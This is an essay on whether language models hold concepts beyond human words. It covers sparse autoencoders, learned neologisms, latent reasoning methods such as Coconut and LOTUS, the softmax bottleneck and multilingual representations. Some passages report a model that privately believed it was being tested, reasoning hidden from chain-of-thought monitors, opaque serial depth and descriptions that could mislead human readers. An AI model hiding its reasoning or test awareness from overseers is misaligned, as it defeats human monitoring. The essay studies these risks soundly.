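To look for features that are not single neurons, researchers commonly use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of candidate directions. For a hidden state h, it looks for directions d<sub>i</sub> and strengths a<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative, that keep this total small:

‖h − Σ a<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>‖² + λ Σ a<sub>i</sub>

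The first part is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, and λ sets how heavily. The directions that remain after training are the candidate features. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active, looks at the words the feature makes more likely, and proposes a label.

Labels made this way can be wrong even when they look obvious. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When researchers suppressed one of them and asked the model for the colour of grass, it answered "Red". Suppressing the other didn't affect that question, but it changed the model's answer when they asked for the code that web pages use for green. The first feature is about naming the colour and the second is about its numerical code, and the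 researchers could tell them apart only by following their effects on the rest of the model.

Suppose a researcher reads the passages in which a feature is most active and can't find anything they have in common. The model may have a concept that people lack, but there are more ordinary explanations. Two familiar concepts may share one direction, in which case the passages should fall into two groups that the model treats differently. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that, in rare cases, also represents tornadoes.

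The method may also be at fault. When Cammarata's team labelled the *Titanic* neuron, their tool listed several apparently unrelated jobs. In many of these cases the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding words. The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the researcher's choice of λ and the number of candidate directions. Autoencoders lose information too. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one hidden state with the version rebuilt by an autoencoder of that time usually makes a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Using neurons avoids this loss, and Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that descriptions of a model's computations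 in terms of neurons are as sparse as those in terms of autoencoder features.

If a feature is only an artifact of the method used to find it, suppressing it should have little effect on the model, and a different method should not find it. A harder test for a new concept is whether people who study enough examples can predict where the feature will respond next, even if they cannot define it. Kuhn's historian learns "phlogiston" in much this way, and chess grandmasters have learned unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program trained by playing against itself.

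### Adding one word to a frozen model

Researchers can give a model a new word and see how the model interprets it, instead of searching the model for unnamed features. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

They first froze the model's weights, then added one token to the vocabulary it can read. Every token has an *embedding*, the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads that token, and they copied the new token's embedding from a neutral word such as "single". They collected 700 questions and appended to each a request for a "~ answer" (with the new token in place of the ~), without explaining what the token meant. They paired each question with three answers that showed some behaviour, such as flattering the user, which made 2,100 examples. The training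 algorithm then adjusted only the new embedding, to make these answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely.

The team tried seven simple behaviours and tested each new word on 100 other questions. They scored it by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

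For instance, Gemma's normal replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples of one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A new word that closed 98% of this gap brought Gemma's average down to about two sentences. The last two columns of the table give the results of tests of the model's own account of each word.

| Behaviour | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
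|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery (score of 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal (score of 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer (score of 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

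They also tried five more complex concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for steering models, such as words related to islands or payments. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers prompted with the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and answers prompted with a description of the concept scored between 1.72 and 1.92. Answers prompted with neither scored between 0 and 0.4. Only the new word for the payments concept did noticeably worse than the description.

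Because the model was frozen, it must already have been able to produce each behaviour, and training the new embedding only found an input that triggers it. In the terms of the earlier sections, the new word makes these behaviours easier to reach without adding expressive power. The model cannot write the word, because the researchers added it only to the tokens the model can read.

### Asking the model what the word means

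Hewitt and colleagues then prompted Gemma to define each word. Its output for the word for wrong answers described them as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although Gemma's training had included only examples and no descriptions.

A fluent explanation may still be made up, so the researchers tested it with *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the behaviour came back. To produce the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into a single prompt. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words.

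A high score does not prove that the description gives the word's meaning. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but answers can be wrong in many other ways. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that the description of the word that makes Gemma say "like" a lot may come partly from Gemini's reading of the "likes" in Gemma's replies, and not only from Gemma's account of the word.

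Their oddest result came from an early, informal experiment with one-sentence answers. They asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word, and one of them was "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average reply dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered in part: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's typical reply from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the work, adds that Gemma's replies lack this terse tone when it is asked directly for a single-sentence answer, so "lack" describes the new word better in one respect than the obvious English phrase.

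Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*. It shows that the two models connect "lack" with brevity in a way that English speakers do not, but brevity is a familiar concept. Several of the other odd synonyms may simply be remnants of the existing words from which the new words were copied. The new words for long and short answers started as copies of "accurate", and the synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". The other odd synonyms also had less effect. For example, "unrivaled", a synonym for the flattery word, closed 25% of the gap.

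A better candidate for a concept without a word came from an experiment that trained three new words together. One stood for short answers, another for answers with more numbers, and the third for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. A sentence can define this third property, but nobody could reliably recognize such answers by reading them, and the people whose writing Gemini was trained on certainly had no concept of it. When the researchers used the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead.

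However, much of this success may be due to brevity. The word for short answers produced the property even more often, in 72% of answers. The evidence that the third word means something beyond "short" comes from combining it with the word for numbers. The number word alone produced the property in 10% of answers, and the two words together produced it in 24%, while only 4% of those answers were short. Gemma had therefore learned some, but not much, of a regularity that people cannot see.

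### Languages that nobody speaks

All this assumes that a model's features can stand for something more abstract than which words tend to occur together. On a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, they can't. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested that view in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by asking models to write in invented languages, given descriptions but no examples. They designed the languages so that correct output would look very unlike ordinary text. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, all well behind today's best models, and tested Qwen both with and without written reasoning.

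In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English and told the model to build a new language from them. A model might copy such pairs just because it has seen them, so another prompt showed the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs when the prompt called for the new language and 0.2% when it called for ordinary English. OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

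In other tasks, the models had to go against the usual associations between words by adding an irrelevant second verb to every verb and marking it with the ending -qw. When the instructions stressed that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, every model produced pairs that were less similar in meaning. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, which suggests that the stricter rule was harder to follow.

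The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. Models had to follow about 15 such rules at once, and every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did. A second translation task had about 17 rules and replaced letters with numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen sometimes got the answer exactly right.

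The models had almost certainly not memorised the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages. Their results make it hard to argue that models handle only surface patterns. They are weaker evidence on whether a model can go beyond the concepts of the people who wrote its training text, because people invented the rules and explained them in English, using familiar ideas such as tense and kinship. The sharp drop on the second translation task also shows how much the weaker models depended on familiar-looking text, even when the relations they had to preserve were much the same.

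### Whether ordinary words are enough

The new-word experiments grew out of a broader claim in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people and machines sort the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. One of their examples is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no person had thought of, and they say nobody has yet worked out what it was.

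They also argue that familiar labels mislead researchers. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers who use that name will tend to assume the neuron matches the human notion of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways they have yet to discover. This caution is reasonable for the neuron studies too, since anyone who expects to find human concepts will be inclined to accept a human label.

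A critic could reply that new words are unnecessary, because people often explain unfamiliar things by combining familiar words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that any concept may be describable in ordinary language, but think the description could be too long and cumbersome to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

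Given that concession, their title overstates their argument. If a long enough description would do, existing vocabulary can express the machine's concepts, but the descriptions are too long for people to work with. A definition that doubles in length ten times has the same problem. The later experiments don't settle how serious this problem is. The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but people had chosen most of those behaviours and already had names for them. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* concedes that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned.

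A more ambitious test of ordinary words is to translate whole hidden states into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other reconstructs the original list of numbers from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. In principle, anything the description leaves out causes errors in the reconstruction, so the method roughly measures how much of a hidden state a passage of English can express.

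In all three Claude models the team studied, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they mentioned a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team confirmed what the descriptions showed with other methods. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or understandable to people. Two copies of one model could start using English words in a private sense, as Gemma used "lack", and still rebuild the numbers accurately while misleading a human reader.

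Other tools look only for what a model is about to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that models have a small set of representations they can report and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. Their tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts in that set. It sometimes produces spurious words, some of which are filtered out by a later version described in the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). If this account is right, unnamed regularities are more likely to be in the automatic processing, where such a tool would not find them.

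On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

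## Whether a model's reasoning has to pass through words

If models do some of their thinking without writing it down, they might reach ideas that they could not write down at all. Whether they can depends on the difference between what a model can hold in a hidden state and what it can pass on to its next step. A hidden state may contain patterns that no word describes, but the model adds only one token to its text at each step.

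### What tokens can spell

Tokens don't strictly limit what a model can express, since in most current models they can spell any text. Lavoisier named oxygen using existing letters. A model can likewise coin a word, define it in a sentence and use it from then on. It can also write equations and programs, or set out the rules of a new notation.

In principle, text could even record a whole hidden state, though the record would be long and take work to interpret. Suppose the state has 4,096 numbers and a computer stores each in 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so recording the state would take nearly 4,000 tokens. Readers would still have to learn what the numbers do in the model, much as Kuhn's historian had to learn "phlogiston".

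### The softmax bottleneck

The last layer of a model does set a narrower limit, on which combinations of probabilities the model can assign to possible next tokens. The model's final hidden state is a list of numbers, h, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Because h has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, the model cannot set every score independently. Researchers call this the *softmax bottleneck*.

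The smallest case has three tokens, placed at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and h is a single number. The scores are h, 2h and 3h.

| h | Scores | Probability of token 1 | Probability of token 2 | Probability of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, −2, −3 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

Token 3 scores highest when h is positive, and token 1 does when h is negative. The middle token can never score highest, whatever the rest of the network computes. Its probability never rises above one third, though the program may still draw it by chance.

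A second number in the hidden state solves the problem. If the middle token moves to (2, 1) and the others stay at (1, 0) and (3, 0), then h = (0, 5) gives scores of 0, 5 and 0, and the middle token gets a probability of about 99%.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, describe the general rule that a token can never score highest if it lies inside the shape formed by the other tokens, as 2 lies between 1 and 3. They searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for such tokens and found them in only 13, all translation models. The tokens were rare and mostly junk.

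*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for every token to be able to score highest, however many tokens there are. If the tokens lie around a circle, for example, each one scores highest when h points at it. The bottleneck still rules out some complete sets of probabilities. Grivas and colleagues show that with four tokens and two dimensions, a model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this partly restricts what models express in practice.

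Godey and Artzi think the greater harm comes during training. The corrections that adjust the rest of the network must pass back through the same output layer, and in the models they measured, the corrections lost 95–99% of their size there. They trained eight models with identical bodies but output layers of different widths. The widest, with 4,096 dimensions, matched the final performance of the narrowest, with 32, after about a sixteenth of the training text.

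They also made up a language in which every text consists of one repeated symbol. A network with suitable weights could continue such texts almost perfectly, however many symbols the language had. But training became less reliable as the vocabulary grew towards 131,072 symbols, and at the largest sizes the training algorithm did not find such weights at any learning rate they tried.

The bottleneck doesn't keep a model from writing about a particular idea. It limits the odds the model can give different tokens at a single step, but an idea usually takes many tokens and can be worded in many ways.

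### One token at a time

Written reasoning, which researchers call *chain of thought*, passes limited information from one step to the next. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how the model reduces a hidden state to one token at each step, then has to read that token back as ordinary text.

Later tokens can still draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layer below it computed. A result from the top layer therefore cannot return to the first layer for more processing unless the model outputs it as a token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) makes the same distinction between broad access to earlier hidden states and a narrow path from the top layer back to the first.

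This limits how long a chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without writing anything. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the length of the longest such chain the model's *opaque serial depth*. For a standard model, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rough formula:

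depth ≈ layers × (4 log<sub>2</sub> D + log<sub>2</sub> n + 17)

Here D is the number of entries in a hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds. A model with 60 layers and 4,096 entries, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The depth stays the same however long the model reasons in writing, because every written token ends one chain and starts another. If the model fed its hidden states back to itself 1,000 times without writing, the depth would be nearly five million.

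According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), writing a step down also allows precise calculation, because choosing a token commits the model to one path, but that commitment makes an early mistake more serious.

### How Coconut works

In *latent reasoning*, a model carries out some or all of its intermediate steps without writing tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced the best-known early example, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it at Meta, starting with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

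An ordinary model looks up the embedding of the token it has just written and uses that as its next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the last hidden state, which has the same number of entries as an embedding. Hao and colleagues call each hidden state used this way a *continuous thought*. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to writing after a fixed number of thoughts.

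The model learns to do this in stages. It first trains on questions with fully written solutions. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step. Later stages replace the remaining steps in order, until only thoughts remain between the question and the answer. At every stage, the training algorithm scores the model only on the remaining text, so it rewards a thought for helping the model write what comes later, whether or not the thought resembles the step it replaced.

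Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on grade-school maths problems and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles use invented categories, with statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right category. ProsQA has more chains that lead elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for the two main methods, the average number of tokens or thoughts in brackets.

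| Method | Grade-school maths | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Staged training with blank tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut was far better than written reasoning on ProsQA and clearly worse on maths. When the written-reasoning model hit a dead end in a puzzle, it sometimes made up a statement to get out. Hao and colleagues thought Coconut avoided this by keeping several routes open. In one puzzle, they made it write its next step after a single thought, and the most likely category was "lempus", at 33%. After two thoughts, the most likely was "rorpus", on a different route, at 87%. They compared this to *breadth-first search*, in which a program extends every route by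 one step before extending any of them further.

### What the thoughts contributed

The version in the fourth row of the table casts doubt on this explanation. It replaced the thoughts with identical blank tokens, so no hidden state went back to the start of the network, yet it did just as well on the logic puzzles. The feedback helped only with maths, where Coconut beat the blank tokens by ten percentage points.

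Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, followed this up with their own versions of the models. The one with blank tokens showed the same signs of breadth-first search. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages showed the reverse pattern. They then removed the thoughts from the trained models. Coconut's score on the logic puzzles barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but its arithmetic score fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.

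A model may use its thoughts even if it can do without them. Aswal and colleagues tested for this by giving a model the wrong question and then restoring, piece by piece, the hidden states it would have had with the right one. Restoring the thoughts did nothing to bring back the right output on the logic puzzles, but it helped a great deal on arithmetic. Coconut's best result, on ProsQA, is therefore poor evidence for the power of wordless reasoning. On arithmetic, where its thoughts contributed to the answer, written reasoning beat it.

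### Latent reasoning since Coconut

Coconut produces its thoughts one after another. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes this from methods that refine a set of thoughts together, and from methods that do the extra work within the model's layers, without separate thoughts.

A team at the University of Maryland took the last approach in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* reports that their model has eight layers and can run the middle four repeatedly before it writes a token, so 25 passes make it equivalent to a 104-layer model. The team trained it with this loop from the start, and it stops looping when its hidden states settle. It solved about 28% of a set of elementary maths problems, while OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, solved 4%.

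Methods closer to Coconut fell behind written reasoning as models grew. On grade-school maths, one of the best matched written reasoning with GPT-2, at 42.6% against 42.7%, but trailed it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at 62.3% against 71.5%. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, a method that nearly closed this gap. LOTUS sets aside six blocks of 25 positions for the reasoning and runs them all through the model together, several times. During training, each position also has to predict the matching token of a written solution. LOTUS scored 70.0% and finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare calculations, it scored 68.1% against 68.4% for written reasoning and was nearly seven times as fast.

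These problems are easy, and almost all take six steps or fewer. Yerram, He and Choi (2026) report in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* that longer reasoning is harder to compress. They tested a Coconut-like method and one of their own. Both were competitive with written reasoning when the written solutions averaged 25 or 62 tokens. On harder problems, with written solutions of about 350 tokens, the better method was only about 40% as accurate as written reasoning. They did not test LOTUS, and Fan and colleagues did not test such problems, so nobody has shown that LOTUS would do better on them.

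*Full-bandwidth Transformer* combines the two channels by adding the model's top hidden state to the written token before the next step. Billion-parameter models built this way matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and tended to write shorter reasoning.

A model can also reason in tokens that aren't words. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a model reasons in a reserved set of new tokens that have no meaning when training starts. It matches or beats written reasoning while using far fewer tokens. A few of the new tokens become very common and most stay rare, as with words in a language. The paper presents this as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts, but the evidence is weak, since many processes that have nothing to do with meaning produce the same pattern.

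The leading models still reason largely in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce a long chain of thought before they answer. In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra also loops through some of its layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor. Redwood Research considers greater depth a possible cause, but Fortune (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying monitoring may become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

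### From wordless reasoning to new concepts

A model that reasons without words may still be limited to the concepts that words supply. Hao and colleagues were partly inspired by evidence that people can reason with little use of the brain's language areas, but those people had learned language first. Coconut has a similar history. It was first trained on ordinary text and then learned to reason from written solutions. When it wasn't trained on those solutions in stages, it did no better than a model that skipped the reasoning.

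LOTUS's hidden states stay even closer to written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues stopped training them to match written steps, the model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. With that training, its most likely token at each position matched the written solution 71% of the time. The hidden states also gave some weight to other valid ways of reaching the answer, but these were also ordinary arithmetic.

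A hidden state can take far more values than there are tokens, but a value between two familiar ones need not represent a new concept. A state halfway between "lempus" and "grimpus" may only keep both options open, which the phrase "lempus or grimpus" also does. Premise 1 of the supplied-concepts argument is about where a model gets its concepts, and a model that reasons without writing out its steps still got them from the same text.

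These experiments don't show that latent reasoning is limited to familiar concepts, either. Coconut's training doesn't require its thoughts to match the steps they replace, and Hao and colleagues suggest that these thoughts could represent reasoning better than human language does. Researchers usually interpret a thought by checking which tokens it makes likely, so they could miss a concept that has no word. Even a readable thought may be misleading, because Aswal and colleagues found that numbers from the written solution also showed up in models without the feedback loop. They recommend treating thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

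A pattern in the thoughts would be better evidence for a new concept if it changed a model's answers to many different problems and no written description of reasonable length could replace it. None of these experiments tested for such a pattern.

Reasoning without words also has a drawback. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that a continuous space could open up all kinds of possibilities that turn out not to help. Written text contains patterns of reasoning that have worked for people. A model that doesn't rely on those patterns needs some other way to separate useful new patterns from useless ones.

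## How the language a model works in changes its answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, it has to use some language, and most current models can use dozens. Researchers can therefore test linguistic relativity on a single model by asking it the same question in English and then in Chinese. The model has no memory of the first attempt when it makes the second.

If a model answers the same question differently in two languages, the difference may come from the structure of the languages, the culture recorded in their texts, or the amount of training text in each. A model might describe weddings differently in Chinese because Chinese people write about Chinese weddings. It might also be better at most things in English because it was trained on far more English than Chinese. Only an effect of structure would be linguistic relativity as Whorf understood it.

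To tell these explanations apart, researchers need tasks or languages that hold some of the possible causes constant. Maze tasks hold culture constant, because a maze's layout is the same in every culture. Comparing French with Occitan, a closely related minority language of southern France, keeps the languages similar while varying the amount of training text, since models have much more French to learn from.

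### One concept of a mill, or many

A change of language should matter less if a model uses the same concepts in every language than if it has separate ones for each. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether concepts are shared in this way by swapping hidden states between translations. In the paper's example, EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its hidden states at that word with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill". Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average, so the model must represent "mill" in a form it can also turn into French.

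The team did this with 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points during training. From early in training, and for most pairs of languages, the model produced the swapped-in word at least as accurately as it translated that word normally. The method worked better for languages with a larger share of the training text. Some of the apparent gains in accuracy came from other changes in the model's behavior. For instance, the model tended to copy the French word *coin*, which means "corner", straight into English, and swapping in hidden states made such copying less likely.

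Other researchers have asked whether the shared concepts are really English ones. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes a study in which a model's first layers processed each language separately and its middle layers used a common representation. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports in its review of earlier work that several teams found this common representation is closest to English, whatever language the user writes in.

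How much a model's concepts are shared between languages may depend on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports that English and Mandarin share almost no concepts in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, but share more in the multilingual models Llama and Qwen. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports on a model that was given 948 audio clips with English prompts. In the middle layers, the word closest to each hidden state was English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%. The idea of music showed up as the English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian words for it. The method always returns some word, so an English result doesn't prove that the concept is specifically English.

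Even when a model shares a concept across languages, learning another language may still change that concept. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They tested whether the second language affected English concepts, for example by moving "wedding dress" along a line from "red" to "white". They rotated one model's representation space to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts along 50 such lines.

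Two models trained only on English also disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights. The last column of the table shows how much more the bilingual models disagreed with the English-only models than the English-only models disagreed with each other, so zero means no extra disagreement.

| What the researchers matched | English-only model | Bilingual model | Extra disagreement, same English texts / different ones |
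|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps of English | 1,500 of English, 1,500 of the other language | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps of English | 1,500 of English, 1,500 of the other language | 0.53 / 0.32 |

The extra disagreement was small at the input and largest in the middle layers. This is the best evidence that a second language changes English concepts, because the models in the top row were trained on equal amounts of English, so a shortage of English can't be the cause. But the bilingual model in that comparison was trained for twice as long, and spending the extra 1,500 steps on computer code might have changed its English concepts too. When the total amount of training is equal, the bilingual model gets half as much English. The design also can't separate the effects of a language's structure from those of its culture, because Chinese texts contain both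 Chinese grammar and descriptions of Chinese customs, such as weddings.

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared how two multilingual models represent the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. The relations matched better across languages for social and cultural concepts than for nature and motion, the opposite of what one might expect. For social concepts, the differences grew with the geographic distance between languages, which suggests that contact between cultures plays a part. For every kind of concept, less closely related languages differed more. This could be because related languages have similar structures, but they usually share much of their history too.

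### Causes before effects

Grammar has a more direct role in an experiment on word order. English speakers readily put an effect before its cause, as in "the road is closed because a tree fell". Chinese speakers can do this too, but usually put the cause first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote 400 short chains of events in both Chinese and English, on subjects such as housework and public transport. One is "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model must say what happens last if the toaster heats. A second version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

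| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |

Reversing the order lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by about 14 points in Chinese and less than 3 in English. The researchers measured how heavily each layer drew on each part of the sentence. On the reversed Chinese sentences, the small model relied too much on the opening words, as if whatever came first had to be the cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn the reasoning habits of a language and apply them rigidly.

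Results from the larger Qwen models don't support such a general conclusion. These models were given the same Chinese sentences, with the same grammar, and did as well or better with the effect first, so Chinese grammar can't be what stopped the smallest model. The researchers suggest that reversed sentences are rare in Chinese text, which would give a small model too few examples to learn from. If so, the structure of a language matters indirectly, by making some sentences common and others rare, and a more capable model can make up for it. The test sentences are also unnatural, as in "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts, which originates from toaster heats", and a small model may handle odd phrasing worse in one language than in another.

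### Mazes, sums and mown lawns

For *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) gave eight models identical mazes with instructions in English or Icelandic. At each step, a model received its coordinates, the coordinates of the exit, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a record of where it had been. It then chose north, south, east or west. There were five mazes of each size, from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, and a run ended in failure if the model kept returning to the same square, up to ten times. The table gives the largest size at which a model solved at least one maze. (GPT-4o-mini has no entry in either language.)

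| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | 15 or more | 15 or more |

Across all the models, the advantage for English was statistically significant, but it was not significant for any single model after Einarsson corrected for making eight comparisons. English and Icelandic have matching words for the four directions, unlike Tzeltal and Dutch in the experiments with toy animals, and nothing in Icelandic culture makes a grid of numbers harder to follow. The most likely explanation is therefore the amount of training text, which Einarsson also favours, although two languages are too few to confirm it.

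Einarsson also concludes that models get their spatial reasoning from patterns in language, not from an independent mechanism. OpenAI's o3 is a counterexample. In both languages, it solved every maze, and it also solved a 30 × 30 maze but failed at 40 × 40.

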